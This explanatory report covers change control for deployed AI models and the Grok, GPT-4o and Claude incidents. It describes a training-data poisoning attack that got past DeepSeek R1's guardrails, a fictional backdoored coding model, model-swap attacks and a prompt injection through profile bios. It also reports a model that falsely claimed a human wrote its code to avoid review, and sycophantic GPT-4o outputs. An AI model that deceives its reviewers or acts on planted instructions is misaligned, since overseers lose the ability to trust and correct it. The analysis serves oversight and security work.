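# Change control and authorization for modifying deployed AI models

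## What can be changed in a deployed model, and who can change it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep their AI models on servers they control, and people use the models through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company can therefore change a model's behavior for everyone at any time, and users may learn of the change only from the answers they get. Change control is the process by which a company proposes, reviews, approves, records, releases and, if necessary, reverses such a change. Authorization is recorded permission to make the change from someone entitled to give it. A change that someone makes outside this process is an unauthorized modification, regardless of who wanted it. xAI gave this explanation in 2025 for some of what its chatbot Grok wrote.

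Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the numbers (billions or more) that training produces. A checkpoint is one saved copy of them. A chat product adds instructions, settings, filters and other software, which produce much of what users take for the model's character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the two have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

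### One message through a chat product

When a user sends a message, the company's software assembles the text the model will process, starting with the system prompt. The system prompt contains instructions that an operator places before every conversation, which shape the answers without changing the model's weights. It is written in ordinary prose, so anyone with access can add a sentence and any colleague can read the edit. Edits also take effect quickly. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version of the model took about 24 hours more, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

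People who can read an edit may still be unable to predict its effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an edit the company made in April 2026 to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The added line capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader evaluations later found a drop, which was 3% on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. Outsiders can see only some system prompt text. Anthropic's *System prompts* page carries one version of Claude's core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the others.

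The software adds text that it fetches for each user after the system prompt. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reported that ChatGPT can draw on a subscriber's past chats, files and Gmail, and that OpenAI was adding a display of the sources behind each response. So an old message about a diagnosis might affect the reply about the blood test. A person can read any one of these texts, but they differ for every user, so staff work on the code that chooses what to include or drop. Bugs in that code can be hard to notice. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The change had passed several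 human and automated code reviews and the usual tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The request also includes default settings, such as how long the model should reason before it answers. Each is a single value in a configuration file, so changes are very easy to read, but people still make mistakes. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for some ChatGPT settings and also shortened one it had meant to leave alone. It restored that one 25 days later, on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

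A router may then choose which model answers. OpenAI built GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model with a router between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as continuously trained on signals such as users switching models, so its choices can drift without anyone proposing a particular change. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Routing can also break. InfoQ (2025), a news site for software engineers, reported that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour of August 31, 2025.

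Filters check the user's message, the model's answer or both. Most are classifiers, smaller models trained to detect a kind of content. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its biology filter caught everyday health questions, including ones about lab results, and the system passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic spent several weeks redrafting the written rules behind the classifier and then retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anyone inside the company can read the rules, but the retrained classifier is a set of weights, so they have to test it to learn what it will flag.

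A filter can also set off a change that the user never sees. At launch, Fable 5 weakened its answers without notice when a classifier detected work on building frontier AI models. The original wording of the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted, listed the methods:

- prompt modification;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction;
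- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which attaches a small set of extra trained weights.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers protested, and that within a day the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. The measure was authorized, since Anthropic had chosen it and disclosed it, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that a company could aim similar interventions at one political party or one person and withdraw them quickly, while everything it had published about the model's training remained true. Forethought presents this as a possibility and gives no case of it happening.

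Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, changes the model's weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training of this kind. Engineers train the model on examples of good answers, then rate the model's own answers with a set of reward signals and adjust the weights to make high-rated answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's staff could read the list of signals but could not find the flattery by reading the weights.

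A company can also switch its servers to a different checkpoint. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

Companies rarely disclose how many people can reach each of these layers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give regulators approximate counts of employees and contractors at each tier of access, in a confidential annex, and acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current practice. The staff column in the table is therefore inferred from the kind of work each layer involves, and the speeds are rough.

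| Layer | Time to take effect | Staff who can typically reach it | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Many kinds: product, engineering, policy, on-call staff | Yes |
| Retrieved or appended text | Minutes to hours | Product and data engineers | The code, yes; the text varies by user |
| Default settings | Minutes to hours | Product and infrastructure engineers | Yes |
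| Routing | Hours, or continuously if the router keeps training | Infrastructure engineers, some researchers | Fixed rules, yes; a trained router, no |
| Filters | Weeks to retrain, far less to switch off | Safety staff and the engineers who train classifiers | The written rules, yes; the classifier, no |
| Fine-tune | Weeks to prepare, about a day to roll out | Few: model training teams | The data and settings, yes; the weights, no |
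| Replacement checkpoint | About a day | Few: release and infrastructure engineers | Which file, yes; what is in it, no |

The layers that most people can access are also the quickest to change and the easiest to read. A second person's review is therefore an important check on system prompt edits. Inspecting weights reveals little, so the company relies on tests and on knowing where the file came from.

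### The steps of change control

In a working process, someone proposes a change and explains why. Colleagues review it, the company tests it, and a person with the authority approves it. Staff then release it, often to a small share of users at first, monitor the results, and reverse it if it goes badly. Each step should leave a record.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update went through nearly all of this process. OpenAI's researchers combined several proposed improvements into one candidate model. The company ran its standard evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and gave it to a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could block a launch, and it gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns. It released the update on April 24 and 25, monitored it for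 two days, patched the system prompt on Sunday, and began the rollback on Monday. The change was authorized throughout and was still a bad one. Change control can establish that a company intended a change and can undo it, but not that the change was wise.

How much process a small change needs is debatable. Delaney and colleagues group system prompt updates with bug fixes, as changes that would not by themselves require a new risk assessment of a model in internal use. That rule seems sensible for catastrophic harm, which is their concern. OpenAI and Anthropic have become stricter about changes to everyday behavior. OpenAI concluded that no launch counts as small, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make those changes easier to review and audit.

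### Five sources of a bad change

A bad change can come from a mistake, a rogue employee, an order from leadership, stolen credentials, or an AI agent with access to the company's systems. The failures in the cases so far were all either mistakes or decisions the company made openly and later regretted. This sample is probably skewed, because companies have much more reason to explain a bug than to publicize sabotage.

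An insider is anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it, from an engineer to the chief executive, and an AI agent with such access counts too. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four threat actors: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. They judge nation-states the most likely to attack, given their budgets and their record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, because the law deters them but their access and knowledge make success easier. They include executives among insiders because senior people often have the power to override security controls. These rankings are judgments, and the real attack they describe was carried out by a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny placed malicious text in public code that the Chinese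 company DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past the safety guardrails of its R1 model.

A threat actor is whoever wants the harm, while the five sources are the ways a bad change gets into the company's systems. A foreign intelligence service, for example, would recruit an employee or steal a password. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials, study how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with text designed to pass the filters. The company's next coding model then plants subtle flaws in American software, and nobody notices for nine months. The company's own staff approve the training run in good faith, so until someone finds the intrusion, the records would look like those of an ordinary release that turned out badly.

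AI agents belong on the list because they already do much of the work. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehavior by AI systems as a threat on a par with human insiders. They want developers to report whether models can modify code or raise their own level of access, and how much model-written code goes into production without human review. Anthropic's list of ways Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers includes one incident in which the model tried to avoid a second review by claiming that a human had written its code.

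### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security has three traditional aims: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted), and availability (keeping them running). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while a bad change to a deployed model breaches integrity, even if no secret information leaks.

Work on securing models has dealt mostly with theft. The research organization RAND published a threat model and a set of defenses for weight theft, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. They argue that companies already have a reason to protect availability, because outages reduce revenue. Theft clearly harms the company and rewards the thief, who gets the product of an expensive training run. Tampering is so much less profitable for criminals that Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated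 groups off their list of main threats. Much of the harm from tampering also falls on users, who may never know about it. Some protections, such as strict access controls, help against both theft and tampering, but others only help against theft. For example, a system that watches for huge files leaving the network will not detect an employee adding one sentence to a system prompt.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or slower, and ordinary benchmarks tend to catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. It ranges from a steady political slant, through backdoors (harmful behavior that a particular phrase or context sets off), to "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger. They expect secret loyalties only in models more capable than those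 they were considering. They worry least about political slant, because an evaluator can expose it by asking enough political questions. Such questions can expose a slant trained into the weights before the evaluation, but not one that someone adds to the system prompt a month later.

A basic way to check a model file's integrity is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. An engineer stores the hash of the approved checkpoint, and anyone who later gets the same hash from the file on the servers can be confident that the two files are identical. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks of this kind against what they call model swap attacks, in which an adversary replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned set. The check works only on a finished model, because the weights keep changing during training, so there is no fixed reference to compare.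 A match is no evidence that the approved file was sound, since a backdoor planted during training would already be in the file when it was hashed. A hash of the weights also would not detect a change to the system prompt.

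## The Grok incidents of 2025 and the explanations xAI gave

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it on its own website and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag @grok and get a public reply. By May 2025 xAI also owned X, so one company controlled the model, its instructions and the site that stored its replies. xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) gives its legal name as SpaceXAI LLC, though most coverage still calls it xAI.

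xAI had to explain Grok's behavior three times in 2025. In February and May it said someone had changed the system prompt without permission. In July it blamed a faulty update.

### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025. Musk had advertised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and within days users were posting screenshots in which Grok named Donald Trump or Musk as deserving the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The company added a line to the prompt that kept Grok off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

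That weekend an X user posting as "Wyatt Walls" shared screenshots of another line in the prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported. Grok had been naming both men as leading spreaders of misinformation on X.

Babuschkin confirmed the line in posts that Nolan (2025) quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it "would help". xAI reversed the edit once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that "the system is working as it should".

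Babuschkin's account of the review is less clear. The employee asked nobody, but The Decoder also reported that reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live. Both can be true if the employee put the line into a batch of other edits. They are still different failures, since an employee who changes the live prompt alone bypasses review, while reviewers who overlook a line approve it by accident. xAI never said which description was closer to what happened.

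The innocent explanation is plausible, since staff had just seen xAI fix one embarrassing answer by adding a line to the prompt, and someone may have done the same for the next one. The suspicion that Musk asked for the second line rests on the fact that it protected him and his political ally, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

The claim that the system worked is harder to accept. Users caught the line, and they could do so only because Grok would print its prompt when asked. That was partly luck, because the prompt told Grok never to display the prompt. Babuschkin said this instruction was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

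After the line was removed, Grok's answers criticized Musk again. Its answer to Nolan's question was that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The answers had softened by April, when The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both called the biggest spreader of misinformation difficult to identify, even when a reporter rephrased the question. xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other adjustment, although its evidence was a small set of questions that a reporter typed in by hand. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about controls other than the prompt.

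### May 2025: "white genocide"

On Wednesday, May 14, people who tagged Grok about unrelated topics began getting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the victims of an extermination campaign. Courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed that claim. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, another about a baseball player's salary, and a third about a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In some threads Grok apologized for going off topic and then returned to South Africa. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Aric Toler of The New York Times first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

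The replies stopped after a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that many were then deleted, so much of the surviving public record is screenshots and press reports.

People immediately suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims of this kind, and posted several more just after the incident. The Trump administration had also resettled a group of white South Africans as refugees a few days before. The computer scientist Mark Riedl was widely quoted as saying "One doesn't do that by accident", but 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide* shows that he was describing how xAI might have made the model itself preoccupied with the subject, as Anthropic had once done with Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge. xAI later attributed the incident to a simple edit to the prompt.

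The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday, May 15. VentureBeat, a technology news site, printed it in full. At about 3:15 AM PST on May 14, it reads, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies and values. The company had conducted "a thorough investigation". Its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It then made three promises:

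- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track edits to it, so that the public could review "every prompt change";
- to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review";
- to set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI wrote that a modification "was made" and a process "was circumvented", without saying by whom. The phrase "rogue employee" does not appear in the statement, though headlines used it, as did Grok in a joking reply to a user. In his February posts, as Nolan quoted them, Babuschkin described someone well-meaning. The promise about employees implies that an employee made the change, but xAI did not say so. Unlike Babuschkin in February, the company also did not say that Musk was uninvolved, and Musk had not commented when Platformer went to press.

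"Circumvented" could cover several events. An engineer might have used direct access to the live prompt to skip the review tool, or approved their own edit. A senior person might have told a colleague to approve the edit without reviewing it, or an outsider might have used an employee's account. xAI said when the edit was made but not when it was removed, and it did not publish the text of the edit.

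The purported text of the instructions came from Grok itself, which gave a copy to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. One version, reproduced in *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, ends "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain the reply the wrestling fan received. But chatbots invent such text, and Grok's versions conflicted. It told CNBC that no one had programmed it to promote the idea of white genocide, yet it blamed its makers in replies reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). Grok also draws on posts from X, where users were accusing xAI of programming it this way, so it may have been repeating the accusation.

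On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. If so, some effect of the edit outlasted the "white genocide" replies, which had stopped the day before. Another possible cause is the official instructions that xAI published on GitHub on May 15, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as Newsday reported. By May 21 Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about both the Holocaust and "white genocide".

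### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

That summer, Musk publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He also vowed to use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

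Over the July 4 weekend xAI changed Grok's prompt and published the new version, which included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Reporters could read both instructions, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) discussed the first on the morning of July 8. The same day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

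Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). On July 11, xAI apologized on Grok's account for the "horrific behavior". It said a recent update had introduced "deprecated code" (old code due for removal) that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said this code included an outdated plain-language instruction that had returned to the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of whatever thread it was in, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI called the incident isolated and said the underlying model was not at fault.

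This time xAI said that staff had shipped an update containing something it should not have, and did not describe the change as an unauthorized modification. By that account, the July incident was a mistake rather than the work of a rogue insider. Musk's remark fits this reasonably well, since a bot instructed to match the mood of a thread will comply with whoever sets that mood.

xAI's statement blamed the instruction "You tell it like it is", which went on to say that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that text in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. So two months after promising that the public could review every prompt change, xAI had been running instructions the public had never seen. Willison attributed this to staff copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and argued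 that the published copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

The published line about politically incorrect claims may also have contributed, and Czopek concluded that Grok's instructions and source material both likely played a role. Because xAI changed the official and leftover wording within the same few days, outsiders could not tell how much each had contributed. xAI presumably could tell by running the model with one line removed at a time.

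### The promises, through 2026

Of the three promises, outsiders can directly check only publication, and xAI kept that promise for a while, apart from a lapse in July. Later that month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion. xAI explained that the model knew it came from xAI and tried to align itself with the company. It then put the corrected prompt on GitHub, where Willison found a new line telling Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis".

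The prompts xAI published never covered all of Grok. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing instructions for several personas, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist meant to persuade users that a secret global cabal runs the world. Those personas are missing from the list of published prompts in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute still gave xAI credit in November 2025 for releasing its prompts regularly. Of the companies it compared, only Anthropic did anything similar, and the institute recorded no transparency on system prompts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

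As of September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository had last changed on November 18, 2025, though other repositories on the page had changed in September. The live prompt has probably changed since November, because xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page lists a string of releases in the spring of 2026, including new features for Grok's website and phone apps. By that spring, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. xAI still labels the repository as the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok bot, without warning that they may be long out of date.

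It is almost impossible for outsiders to judge xAI's promise of stricter checks, because the company never said what the checks were. It has not publicly blamed another unauthorized prompt change since May 2025, but that could mean either that the checks worked or that the company stopped giving that explanation. In July 2025, a bad instruction still reached users through an ordinary update.

The monitoring team is as hard to see. Outsiders can only time the company's responses, and in July the full explanation took three days.

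People who could explain these incidents have been leaving xAI. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counted six of the twelve founders gone by February 2026. Babuschkin, the source of nearly everything known about the first incident, left in August 2025. By then, his post saying that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected had also disappeared from X. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, former employees anonymously told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that people survived by "doing what Elon wants". These are the views of people who left, and they do not cover how xAI reviews prompt edits.

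### Later episodes

Around the turn of 2026, Grok complied with requests to undress real people in photographs, including children. Musk at first joined in, posting "perfect" under a picture of himself in a bikini that he had asked Grok to make, and later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick and Bode on the blog Techdirt. Explicit images of famous women were still on the service in June, months after xAI had pledged to act, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In a suit reported on December 1, 2026, New Mexico alleged that warnings from staff had been ignored. The state named Musk personally as a defendant alongside xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

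Musk's warning put the responsibility on users. xAI had blamed the February and May 2025 incidents on unauthorized changes, but New Mexico alleges that this time employees objected and their superiors carried on anyway. No court has tested this allegation yet.

In August 2026, Grok posted offensive messages after users exploited a loophole involving the bios on their X profiles, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reported. Some of the posts made false accusations against Musk. Three days later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributed the prompt-injection explanation to Grok. In a prompt injection, someone plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. An approval process for prompt edits would not have stopped this, because nobody inside the company has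 to change anything, but the company does decide whether to feed users' bios to the model.

xAI has been quiet about changes elsewhere too. Grokipedia, its machine-written encyclopedia, appears to have stopped updating its articles on April 24, 2026, and the company did not announce it, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found.

### What xAI has not published

The table sets out how much of the record xAI has made public for each of the three 2025 incidents.

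| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the change | Users found it and xAI confirmed it | Not published | xAI quoted lines in its statement |
| Who made it | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not published | Not published |
| Motive | The employee thought it would help | Not published | xAI described a mistake |
| How it passed review | Two descriptions, not reconciled | "Circumvented", without detail | Not published |
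| Edit and approval records | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Investigation report | Not published | Not published, though xAI said it had investigated | Public statement only |
| Consequences for staff | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The May column has the most gaps, and suspicion of Musk was strongest in that incident. An engineer identified on X as the author of the "white genocide" prompt would face serious harassment, which is an ordinary reason to withhold a name. Without identifying anyone, xAI could still have released the wording of the edit, the time someone removed it, and whether the account that made it belonged to an engineer or an executive.

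## How developers approve a change before release

xAI blamed its May 2025 incident on someone circumventing its review of prompt edits, but it never described that review. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about how they approve changes, much of it after an approved change went wrong. Both are fairly specific about the steps and vague about who takes them.

### From proposal to approval

A ChatGPT model update begins with many small adjustments to training. OpenAI's researchers test each adjustment separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate for approval. The separate tests don't measure how the adjustments interact.

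The candidate then goes through four kinds of check:

- automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality;
- long conversations with experienced staff, who know the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave);
- safety evaluations, which for the most capable models include red teaming, where people attack the model to find its faults;
- an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

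Until May 2025, OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and these mostly measured whether a malicious user could get directly harmful output from the model. It used tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. It weighed staff impressions and A/B results together when deciding whether to launch, so good A/B results could outweigh a bad impression from staff.

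A prompt edit usually goes through a shorter approval process. Software teams commonly keep a prompt as a file in a shared code repository. An engineer proposes new wording, the repository shows it beside the old wording, a colleague or the file's designated owner approves it, and automated tests run before release. When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their failures, neither named the role that owned the prompt or checkpoint, or the person whose approval was final. OpenAI described its decision to release the flattering GPT-4o with the words "we decided to launch the model".

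### What triggers a safety review

OpenAI names a final decision-maker for its most dangerous models. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for instance, if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

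A model within the framework's scope goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and the protection against each. The group judges whether the protections are enough.
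4. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision.
5. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership may decide without its participation, appoints its members for one-year terms, and chooses its chair. The board can stop a launch over the chief executive's objection. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. To use that power, the committee must learn of a problem in time. Employees can help, since the framework lets them request a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

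OpenAI's process applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers. This includes every new frontier model, major features that make the old reports inapplicable, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, it ordinarily adds no further safeguards.

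System prompt edits will rarely qualify, because OpenAI tries to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. Editing the live prompt does not change the weights, so it should not take the model past a limit measured that way. One exception would be an edit that deleted an instruction a Safeguards Report relied on.

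This reasoning covers what a model can do but not what it tends to say. An edit like the one that made Grok bring up "white genocide" adds no dangerous ability. In 2025, OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to the Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse. A company could therefore release a politically slanted prompt while fully following its severe-harm process.

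A second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), narrows this gap a little. OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, to meet obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and covers "harmful manipulation", such as election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

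The 2026 framework is also more explicit about updates. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI must reassess the risk if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting that risk no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that changes what a model can do, riskier integrations and serious incidents. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

| Change | Review under OpenAI's published frameworks |
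|---|---|
| New frontier model | Capability tests, advisory group, decision by the chief executive or a designee |
| Further training of an existing model | Possibly lighter tests; full review if capability jumps |
| Fine-tune of a model below High | Ordinarily no additional safeguards |
| Major new feature or form of access | Full review if the existing reports no longer fit |
| System prompt edit | No specific rule |

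A prompt edit may still need approval on security grounds. For models that reach High, OpenAI requires a formal process for authorizing, documenting, testing and approving every modification to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver. A live system prompt is plausibly part of an application, though OpenAI has not said publicly whether it treats prompts that way. Such a process would confirm that an authorized person approved the edit, but not necessarily that anyone checked whether the new wording was harmful.

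### Staged release, rollback and emergencies

Companies can stage a release by number of users or by ability. OpenAI staged GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, by ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it would open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers, and later to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. A developer can therefore document a substantial new product by adding to an existing model's system card.

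Releasing a change in stages limits how many people a bad change reaches. It helps developers detect a fault only if the fault appears during a stage and someone is measuring something that would reveal it.

To roll back a model, a company needs the earlier checkpoint and its settings. OpenAI spread its GPT-4o rollback over about a day to keep the service stable, and used an edited system prompt as a stopgap. Patching first makes sense in an emergency because the rollback, which removes the cause, takes longer.

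The Sunday-night prompt edit was itself a change to a product with about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI has not published who approved it or what tests it ran. Waiting for a full evaluation would have left the flattery in place for longer, but a process that lets well-meaning staff skip the usual checks also lets anyone else with access skip them. Many software teams let the engineer on duty act at once, on condition that colleagues review the change soon afterwards. This safeguard depends on the later review, which is easy to forget once the crisis is over. xAI had a somewhat similar problem in February 2025, when staff patched Grok's prompt to stop one embarrassing answer and within days the prompt also contained the line protecting Musk and Trump.

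When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI's advisory group handles the report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on any immediate response. Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI also has an incident plan for sorting, investigating and fixing safety problems reported by staff, users, regulators or the press. It may hold a retrospective "if needed". Neither framework sets a deadline for reviewing an emergency edit after it is made.

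### The flattering GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

The automated evaluations, including those of behavior, and the A/B test had both favored the launch. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this update had added the same kind of feedback as a training signal. The model had therefore been trained on part of what the test measured. OpenAI conceded only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but this overlap probably explains part of the failure.

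Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Their warning was right but vague, while two measurements were clear and favorable. A company that held back every update that made a tester uneasy would release very little. OpenAI's mistake seems to have been having no rule for when testers' unease should outweigh favorable measurements, which left the decision to whoever was weighing the evidence at the time.

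OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The fuller account followed within days, on May 2. In it OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behavior explicitly at every launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block;
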